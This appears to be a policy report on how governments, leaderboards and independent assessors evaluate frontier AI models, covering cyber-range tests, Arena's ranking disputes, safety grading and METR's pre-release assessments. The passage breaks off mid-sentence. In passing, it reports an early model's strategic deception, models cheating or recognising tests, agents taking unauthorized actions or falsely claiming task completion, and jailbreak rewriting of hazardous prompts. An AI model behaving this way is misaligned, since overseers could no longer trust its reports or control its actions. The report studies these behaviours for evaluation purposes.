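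Results from 2026 have overtaken the cyber figures. An updated version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and "Cooling Tower", a range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview and noted that capabilities can jump between versions of the same model. A single test before release may therefore miss a lot, which is an argument for continuing access.

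### How a pre-deployment test runs

Neither the UK institute nor its US counterpart can legally require a developer to provide a model, so a test starts with a voluntary agreement on access and confidentiality. The developer then lets the evaluators use a near-final model, usually through a private connection to its own servers.

The evaluators may need two versions of the model. They use one without safeguards to measure capability, and the one the public will get, with its filters switched on, to measure the safeguards. If the model writes a working attack in the first test but refuses in the second, it is safe only as long as its safeguards hold.

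Automated questions can run in hours, but long agent tasks and expert red-teaming take days or weeks. The evaluators then send their findings to the developer, which can fix problems and decides whether to release the model. The developer or the institute may later publish a summary. The UK and US institutes published joint summaries in late 2024 for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

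The developer controls the timing at almost every step. If it gives evaluators the model a week before launch, they must skip slow tests, and a late change to the model can make their results out of date.

### The US center and its agreements

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

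The second gap has since narrowed. On 5 May 2026, the center, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

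Developers frequently give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across government, gives regular feedback. These arrangements are the best evidence for the claim about access, since a company has obvious reasons not to give outsiders an unreleased model with its safeguards removed.

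The center became CAISSI in autumn 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) interprets "super intelligence" using the existing legal definition of AI, so the new name doesn't mean that the center tests only superhuman systems.

CAISI's mandate covers more than the safety of American models. According to NIST, the center also evaluates rival countries' AI systems, checks them for backdoors and foreign influence, and assesses how widely people adopt foreign AI. It also represents US interests abroad against what the government considers "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". It has published assessments of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4, and can test such models without the developer's agreement once anyone can download them.

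### Executive Order 14409

CAISI leads the unclassified tests. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a separate, classified process for cyber capabilities, in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, has a central role.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, how strong a model's cyber capabilities must be for it to count as a "covered frontier model", which the order doesn't define.

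A developer that takes part would go through these steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If so, it gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
3. It works with the government to choose those partners, who get early access to promote secure innovation and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

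The 30 days are a maximum and come before release to the partners, which may be well before public release. An earlier draft specified 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The order sets no minimum period for the partners to use the model before everyone else gets it, although a bank or power company would need time to fix any weaknesses it found.

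The framework is voluntary, though some reports wrongly call the review mandatory. The order states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That wording stops officials from using the section as a basis for licensing, but Congress can still pass a licensing law, and agencies keep the powers they already have.

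Developers may still feel pressure to take part. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that the review periods and trusted partners could "harden into de facto compliance expectations". The Congressional Research Service, by contrast, worries that major developers could decline, the NSA could set a narrow threshold, or the review could be too short to find the risks. It also points out that a government store of sensitive model details would be a target for attackers.

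A secret threshold has some merit for cyber tests, because developers could tune a model to score just below a published one. But developers can't easily plan for a threshold they don't know, and the public can't tell whether officials apply it consistently. The order lets the government share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which solves the planning problem only if officials choose to share enough.

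### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by 27 July. Anyone could then download it, remove its safeguards and run it privately. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint cyber assessment on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two main tests. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model tries to build an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. The benchmark records how far the model gets, from triggering a crash to "arbitrary code execution", where an attacker can run any program on the target.

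The other test was "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | Not reported | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
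| Full attacks completed | Not reported | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

In June, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the most cyber-capable model with public weights. The US average on ExploitBench comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

Kimi K3 scored 32% without achieving arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks, so the score must include credit for earlier stages. The row for arbitrary code execution is therefore a better measure of the danger. If the tasks were a random sample of similar flaws, the Wilson interval for 0 out of 41 would run from 0% to about 9%, far below the leading models' average of 49%.

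The evidence from complete attacks is weaker. With ten attempts, one success gives a confidence interval of about 2% to 40%, and six successes give about 31% to 83%. The intervals overlap, although Kimi K3 is also well behind on the average number of steps.

The evaluators switched off the US models' system-level safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals probably don't explain the gap. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the evaluators could run, so they had to estimate Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. Their estimates for other models drew on more tasks and more kinds of skill.

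That overall estimate uses a method inspired by item response theory, which comes from school testing. The method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, so solving a hard task counts for more than solving an easy one. On the institutes' scale, a 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, for example from 1 to 1 (a 50% chance) to 10 to 1 (about 91%).

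"The Last Ones" is also easier than a real attack in some ways. It has no defenders, it doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a working attack path. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

The finding that Kimi K3 was far behind was useful only briefly. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the new Kimi model matched a leading US model from June on three new ranges with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. In July, AISI had estimated that models with public weights were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

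This lag may be the most useful thing governments learn from such tests. A closed developer can block users or add filters after release, but nobody can recall published weights. If the lag is about five months, defenders have about that long after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model to prepare for an open-weight model with the same ability and no protections. Governments can make this estimate without Moonshot's cooperation, but they need good tests of the closed models.

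### A chemistry test built with a contractor

Government institutes develop some of their tests with companies. CAISSI developed DualChem with Scale AI, which builds data and testing systems for businesses and governments. The two have worked together under a research agreement since February 2025, and Scale published the benchmark in October 2026.

DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that experts curated the questions and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. Earlier chemistry benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could help either an honest chemist or someone making a weapon.

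Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error on that top score is roughly 4 points. The models often rated the seriousness of the questions differently from the experts. They usually answered even when they identified that a question might have a harmful use.

Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such relationship. That is more worrying than the accuracy figures, because a developer can't fix it just by making a model better at spotting risky questions. However, a high rate of answering isn't necessarily a fault, because most people who ask how to synthesise a compound have ordinary reasons, and a model that refused every dual-use question would be nearly useless to chemists.

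The division of work partly counters the claim that the state must do the testing. The government chose chemistry and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale contributed staff and experience in building benchmarks. Scale kept the questions private to prevent contamination. It also hopes to build similar tests in other fields, so it has a commercial interest in governments wanting more of them.

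### Measuring how much a model helps a person

A model may answer chemistry questions well without making a novice more capable in a laboratory. Uplift studies, the subject of NIST's draft Special Publication 2400-801, directly test whether a model makes people more capable. Uplift can also be beneficial. In its work with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for using private data securely, NIST gives workforce productivity as an example of uplift that evaluators might measure.

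Researchers usually measure uplift with a randomized controlled trial. They randomly split similar people into two groups, give one group a model and the other only the internet, and set both the same task. The uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates. If 30% succeed with the model and 20% without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or 1.5 when expressed as a ratio.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a large trial of this kind. In it, 153 novices worked on five laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Of those with a language model, 5.2% completed the central tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference was well within what chance could produce, although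 the group with a model did somewhat better on most of the five tasks.

Studies of written or computer-based work have found much larger effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials from 2023 to 2026. In one, 57 novices working on computer-based biology tasks were 4.16 times as accurate with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Those models date from about the same time as the laboratory trial, so weaker models are unlikely to explain that trial's smaller effect. A more likely explanation is that laboratory work also requires practical skills, such as keeping cells alive.

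Small trials also miss real effects. Suppose 5% of people succeed without a model and 10% succeed with one. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling with the usual test. One laboratory pilot in the comparison had ten participants in total. A finding of "no significant uplift" from such a study is weak evidence that a model is safe.

In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run these trials and found problems at every stage. Emerging solutions include shared libraries of standard tasks and testing systems that track model versions. Tracking matters because a developer may update its model halfway through an eight-week trial, and the participants would then have used two different products.

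Slow trials don't suit a 30-day review. Governments can screen each new model with quick benchmarks and save trials for checking what the benchmark scores mean, but by the time a trial ends, its results apply to an older generation of models.

### Testing across borders

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lets governments compare methods and share some of this work. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024, when the group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

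Members have run three joint testing exercises. In the first, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results. In the second, they tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and so did how reliably language models graded responses compared with human reviewers. The third exercise focused on agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

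The second exercise is a good argument for international testing. A US or British institute that tests mainly in English could miss a weakness that any Telugu speaker would find, and few governments have enough fluent experts to check ten languages on their own. But the exercise didn't require secret knowledge or early access, since the members used models that anyone could download.

Japan's institute, set up in February 2024, brings together several ministries and agencies and publishes guides to evaluation and red-teaming. South Korea opened its own in November 2024 within a government-funded electronics research institute. Both give their governments some testing expertise, but most frontier developers are in the US or China, so neither has had as much access to models before release as the UK and US institutes.

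Cooperating on test methods has been easier than agreeing on what the tests are for. CAISI hosted members in San Diego in December 2025, where they reached a preliminary consensus on good practice for automated tests. NIST (2026) said the consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, and that the center would use further meetings to "advocate for U.S. interests". Other members, particularly the EU, want tests that can support legal duties, which CAISI, under its mandate, regards with suspicion.

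## The case for public rankings run outside government

Most companies choosing an AI model have no government test result to consult and can't afford to test twenty models themselves. Public rankings give them a free comparison. Supporters expect buyers to move to the better models, so that developers have to improve or lose business. A ranking site can test a model as soon as it is on sale, so nobody has to order developers to take part.

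Researchers use the rankings too. David Duvenaud of the Vector Institute calls independent, public evaluations "a public good". His colleague John Willes thinks they matter most for closed models, because independent information about those models is hard to get.

The approach began in universities. In 2022, Stanford researchers released HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which ran 30 models on the same 16 core kinds of task and measured fairness, robustness and toxicity as well as accuracy. Until then, developers had mostly picked their own tests. HELM raised the average share of its core tasks for which a model had results from 18% to 96%. But fixed tests become less useful as models improve. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that models now master in months some tests that were meant to stay hard for years.

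### Ranking by users' votes

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, lets its users write the questions. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models, labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a developer's reputation shouldn't affect it.

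A plain win rate would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each model i a positive strength πᵢ:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Arena converts the strengths into scores, R, on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

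For a 100-point lead, the exponent is −0.25 and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.562, so the stronger model's chance of winning is 1/1.562, or 64%. Users would prefer the weaker model more than a third of the time.

A program picks the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. It can rank two models even if no user has compared them directly. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, the program puts A 200 points above C and predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time. That prediction can be wrong if users compared A and B mostly on code, and B and C mostly on poetry.

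The Text Arena ranking from Arena (2026) for 22 November covers 427 models and more than 9.2 million votes. The table shows five of the models, and its third column gives the results of applying the formula to their scores.

| Model | Score | Chance that the top model beats it | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1,527 | – | $0.05 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1,520 | 51% | $0.03 |
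| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1,507 | 53% | $0.08 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 1,481 | 57% | $0.01 |
| Granite 4.1 8B (IBM) | 1,305 | 78% | $0.01 |

Users would prefer Google's best model to Xiaomi's only 57% of the time, and Google's costs about five times as much, so many companies would reasonably choose Xiaomi's. This comparison is good evidence that rankings help buyers.

The exact order at the top means much less. Claude Opus 4.6 is one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, a much newer model from the same developer, but a one-point lead means voters choose between the two almost evenly. People asking everyday questions may not notice a difference that would be obvious on harder work. Arena now prints a "rank spread" beside each rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own. For example, a model with an interval of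 1,495 to 1,511 can rank no higher than fourth if three other models have intervals that start above 1,511.

The votes also need cleaning. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that removing repeated prompts cuts about 10% of votes, and that under 4% come from conversations where users try to make a model reveal its name. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. It found that these users favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if a model from the same developer had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias, to estimate it and remove it from the scores.

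Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. The original paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), thanks Google and Microsoft, among others, for partial support. Arena became a company in April 2025 and now sells detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, so it ranks some of its own customers. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put its annualized revenue at $100 million in June. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

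Arena now has separate rankings for coding, search, documents, images, video and agents, and it no longer relies only on votes. Its *Product Changelog* lists a factuality ranking from July 2026, a sensible addition because users can easily prefer a confident answer that is wrong. An Alignment Index followed in October. It measures how often agents take unauthorized actions, attribute things falsely or deceive users about having completed a task.

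### The Leaderboard Illusion

The most serious criticism of Arena concerns how it treated different developers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena.

"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, found that some developers could test many unreleased variants of a model under anonymous names and then publish only the best one. It identified 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4.

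Access to data was unequal too. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models from many developers shared 29.7%. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of comparisons, whereas no model from the small company Reka exceeded 3.3%. Developers that hosted their own models saw every prompt users sent to those models, while developers whose models ran on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data. Arena had also quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

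#### Picking the best of 27

Publishing only the highest-scoring variant raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants that each have a true score of 1,500. In evenly matched comparisons without ties, the standard error of a score is about 347/√n points, where n is the number of votes. At 1,000 votes per variant, the minimum under Arena's current rules, the standard error is 11 points. The highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the highest-scoring variant would score about 1,522, or 22 points above its true score, by luck alone. In November 2026, only 20 points separated first place from fifth.

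More votes reduce the gain from luck, which is about 13 points with 3,000 votes for each variant. Votes cast after release also reduce it, because the developer didn't use them to choose the model. If the winning variant had 1,000 votes before release and gets another 9,000 afterwards, the gain shrinks from 22 points to about 2. But by then the developer has already had the publicity of a high score on launch day.

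Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine in between. The confidence intervals overlapped in both cases, so the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise, but a developer that can choose to publish the higher score benefits from that noise.

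#### Arena's reply

Arena disputed the size of the effect. In one place, the paper reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another, about 50 points from testing 20. Arena pointed out that these results depended on how much the variants differed in quality, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above would give a similar figure, so Arena is right that luck alone can't produce a 100-point gain.

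It also argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. This is less convincing, because the variant that Arena's users like best isn't necessarily the best for other purposes. For example, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025, but the downloadable version came 32nd. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns more generally that developers can fit their models to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

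The two sides also disagreed about training on Arena's data. The researchers trained three copies of a small model on different data mixtures and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. Without Arena data, the model beat Llama 3.1 8B 23.5% of the time. When Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, it won 49.9% of the time, a relative gain of 112%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that GPT-4o had judged the answers and that the prompts were a fixed set, so the gain might not carry over to votes by people. That is a fair objection to the 112% figure, but the data probably helps to some extent, since 7.3% of the prompts in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

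Arena replied to the charge of favouritism that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that large companies simply submit more models. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. The researchers had found no sign that smaller developers knew they could do this.

#### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked for five changes. The table compares them with Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

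| Requested change | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted. Developers get the results for unreleased models privately |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Not adopted. Developers can test several, subject to Arena's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Not adopted |
| Show models to users fairly | Partly adopted. Public models usually have equal chances, and the formula gives less weight to models that appear often |
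| List all retired models | Adopted |

Arena also marks the score of any model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until it collects enough new votes after release. This removes most of the effect of luck in picking the best variant. The original plan required 2,000 votes, but the policy no longer gives a number. A developer that wants a score before public release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, which directly addresses the Llama 4 problem. The policy has continued to change. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the April version, let developers choose their model's standing instructions and mentioned extra exposure for new and leading models. The October version mentions neither.

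Large developers keep their main advantage. They can still test many variants in private, and Arena still shares the conversations from those tests to help them improve their models.

### Grades for safe answers

Arena's text ranking measures which answers people like, and people may like a harmful answer. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how often a model responds unsafely to hazardous prompts. MLCommons worked with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation on version 1.0, which *AILuminate* (2025) describes.

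The benchmark covers 12 categories of hazard:

- **Physical harm:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- **Other harm to people or society:** non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy or intellectual property.
- **Harm that depends on the setting:** sexual content and specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice.

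MLCommons has 24,000 English prompts. Developers can practice on half of them to look for weaknesses in their models, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for the official test.

People can't read 12,000 answers for every model, so MLCommons uses a group of language models to check whether each answer breaks the written rules for the hazard being tested. It tuned some of these graders on answers that people had already labelled, and it combines the results from the whole group. Developers have no access to the graders, since they could otherwise train a model to score well with them.

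The final grade depends mainly on a comparison with a reference system, which MLCommons built from the results of openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The last column of this table uses 2% as an illustrative rate of unsafe answers for the reference.

| Grade | Rate of unsafe answers | With a 2% reference |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
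| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% |

"Good" therefore means roughly as safe as a small open model from 2024. In this example, a model with that grade could give up to 30,000 unsafe answers to a million hazardous prompts. Grades near a boundary are also uncertain. If a model fails on 0.9% of 12,000 prompts, the margin of error is about 0.17 percentage points, so its true failure rate could be above the 1% limit for "very good".

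The top grade, "excellent", requires very accurate graders as well as a very safe model. If graders wrongly flag 2 in every 1,000 safe answers, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail 0.2% of the time and could not earn that grade.

No model got the top grade in the first results from MLCommons' safety benchmark, published in December 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was graded "very good", GPT-4o "good", and OLMo, an open research model, "poor". In October 2025, MLCommons published an early version of a jailbreak benchmark, which rewrites hazardous prompts using known attack methods. Under these attacks, the share of safe answers from text models fell by about 20 percentage points on average. A buyer can therefore use a grade from the ordinary test to judge how a model responds to direct requests, but learns much less from it about how well the model resists determined misuse.

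MLCommons gets its money from members and grants. Its members include Google and Meta, whose models it has graded. No member wants a test that favours a rival, so the consortium has some reason to keep its rules neutral. But the members may all prefer a test that doesn't make any of their models look too bad.

### One number from many benchmarks

Buyers who want to know how well a model does difficult work can look at a composite index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. Artificial Analysis, a company that sells research and benchmarking services to businesses, publishes one of the best-known indexes. The AI researcher Andrew Ng is among its investors.

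Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index. The index has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. They include Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a model uses a computer's command line, and HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions. Most of the material is English text.

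Readers can easily check the index's total. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, lists Mistral Large 4's category scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. Their average is 26.05, and the published total is 26.0. If knowledge work counted for half and the other three categories shared the rest equally, the model would score 30.9. Equal weights are easy to understand, but they aren't neutral, since a law firm, for example, has little use for the quarter of the index that measures coding.

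Artificial Analysis replaces the tests in its index when the best models have mastered them. Version 4.0, released in January 2026, dropped three tests for that reason. GPT-5.2 led that version with 51. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Fable 5 first on version 4.1 with 60, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 56 and GPT-5.5 with 55. The best open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, scored 44. Version 5 has since replaced those tests with harder ones, so a 26 on version 5 can't be compared with a 44 from June. The company also reports the average cost, time and number of tokens each model needs per task, which buyers may find at least as useful as the overall score.

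Epoch AI tries to solve the problem of changing tests. It is a non-profit that relies on philanthropic grants and commissioned work, including a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded. Its benchmarking hub collects results from its own runs and from other sources. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains how the index combines nearly 40 benchmarks, including some that the newest models have mastered and some that older models never took.

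The method estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, an easy one with a difficulty of 0 and a hard one with a difficulty of 3. An old model that scores 73% on the easy benchmark has a capability of 1, and a new model that scores 50% on the hard benchmark has a capability of 3. Epoch can compare the two models even though they were never tested on the same benchmark, and would expect the old model to score about 12% on the hard one. This works only if enough other models have been tested on both benchmarks to show how much harder the second one is.

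Epoch derives the weights in its index from the data, whereas Artificial Analysis chooses its own. But Epoch still chooses the benchmarks, so if half of them tested coding, coding would strongly influence the index.

The method also assumes that one number can describe a model reasonably well. Epoch AI found some support for this in a comparison of 17 benchmarks, where the median rank correlation was 0.73 (1 means two benchmarks rank the models identically). The correlation was 0.79 within the same category and still 0.68 across different categories. Part of this agreement probably comes from comparing strong models with weak ones, since a new frontier model beats an old small one at almost everything. A buyer usually compares a few of the best models, and the benchmarks may agree much less about those.

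An index on a constant scale is most useful for following progress over several years. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) analyzes GPT-4's time at the top of the index, the longest of any model. The same issue introduces EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience. Epoch's results suggest that they struggle to. A new benchmark like this can reveal a weakness that an average of existing tests would hide.

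### Dangerous capabilities and unreleased models

These rankings mostly measure what customers want from a model, and few customers want one that can design a pathogen. Arena's users rarely ask for help with that kind of task, and most couldn't judge the answers. AILuminate includes prompts about weapons, but it gives full credit for a refusal, so its grades don't measure a model's knowledge of them. Coding and science tests come closer to measuring dangerous abilities because they test skills that overlap with those an attacker needs, but a high score counts only in the model's favour.

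There are some exceptions. The Vector Institute worked with Google DeepMind to validate and publish DeepMind's own benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. Arena's Alignment Index could expose agents that act without permission, but only after people have started using those agents.

The other limitation is that a public ranking usually starts when a model goes on sale, which is too late to inform the decision to release it. Arena does test models before release, but the results go to the developer and show which variant users prefer.

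As with voluntary tests, competition can't be expected to fill these gaps, because the victims of misuse are usually not the customers. It may sometimes favor less safe models, since a user who asks for something harmful will probably vote for the model that provides it.

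## The case for independent assessors with private access to models

Some evaluators want to examine what developers keep private, such as unreleased models, internal documents and the evidence behind release decisions. They include METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people who use and supervise them; and AVERI, which former OpenAI staff founded to set standards for AI audits.

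These evaluators argue that outsiders can learn little from a released product. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* notes that independent auditors can usually test a model only through its public interface and rarely see its code or training data. Testing the public model reveals nothing about a stronger model that the developer uses only internally, or about whether managers followed their own safety policy. Publishing everything would be a poor solution because some details would help attackers or competitors. The evaluators therefore propose that trusted experts study the private evidence and publish a conclusion that others can rely on.

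Governments could also assess models with private access. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author works at AVERI, argues that most governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models. This is less of a problem in Britain, where UK AISI has tested frontier models since 2023, than in most countries. The paper also warns against giving any single institution too much power over AI oversight. That is a stronger objection, since a government center that has to promote its country's AI industry may not be the best judge of that industry's safety. The paper still recommends that governments set minimum standards for auditors and penalize negligent ones.

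Assessors with early access can warn a developer about problems before it releases a model. In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it, because the model was unusually prone to strategic deception. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it, and reported Apollo's advice in the document it published with the release.

### How an assessment works

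When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it looked only at the model's ability to do AI research and development (R&D). A model that did this work well could greatly speed up AI progress.

The assessor and the developer then agree on a contract covering access, confidentiality, payment and control of the final text. METR did this assessment under an unpaid agreement. Most such contracts are individually negotiated and confidential, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, so readers usually can't compare the terms.

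Access comes in several levels:

- **API:** The assessor sends prompts and reads the answers, as a customer would. The developer may also offer unreleased versions or turn off some of the filters.
- **Reasoning traces:** The assessor can read the text that a model writes while working through a problem, which may show that it cheated or recognised a test.
- **Weights:** The assessor can study the model's internal activity or train it further, for example to check whether it is hiding an ability.
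- **Documents and staff:** The assessor can check claims that no test of a model can settle, such as who approved a release and on what evidence.

For Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of API access with visible reasoning. Anthropic also supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a staff member available for an interview. METR ran a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task and a version of an AI engineering competition. But it based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic told it, and an assessor who does this can find weak reasoning in the developer's claims more easily than false data.

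The developer usually sees the report before publication, and has good reasons to want this, since a draft may contain mistakes or trade secrets. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR signed off on the final text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post (METR, 2026).

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving developers narrower rights than approval over an assessor's report. Developers could correct errors and add evidence, their responses would be on record, and arbitration would settle any remaining disputes. If developers had a right of approval, readers couldn't know whether they had removed an unwelcome sentence.

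### Time horizons

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human takes to complete the task.

METR estimates the length of a task by paying professionals to attempt it. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR usually takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators first adjust the harness on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model six times on each task in a larger set and check the runs for cheating. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

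METR then fits a logistic curve, which predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write the curve is:

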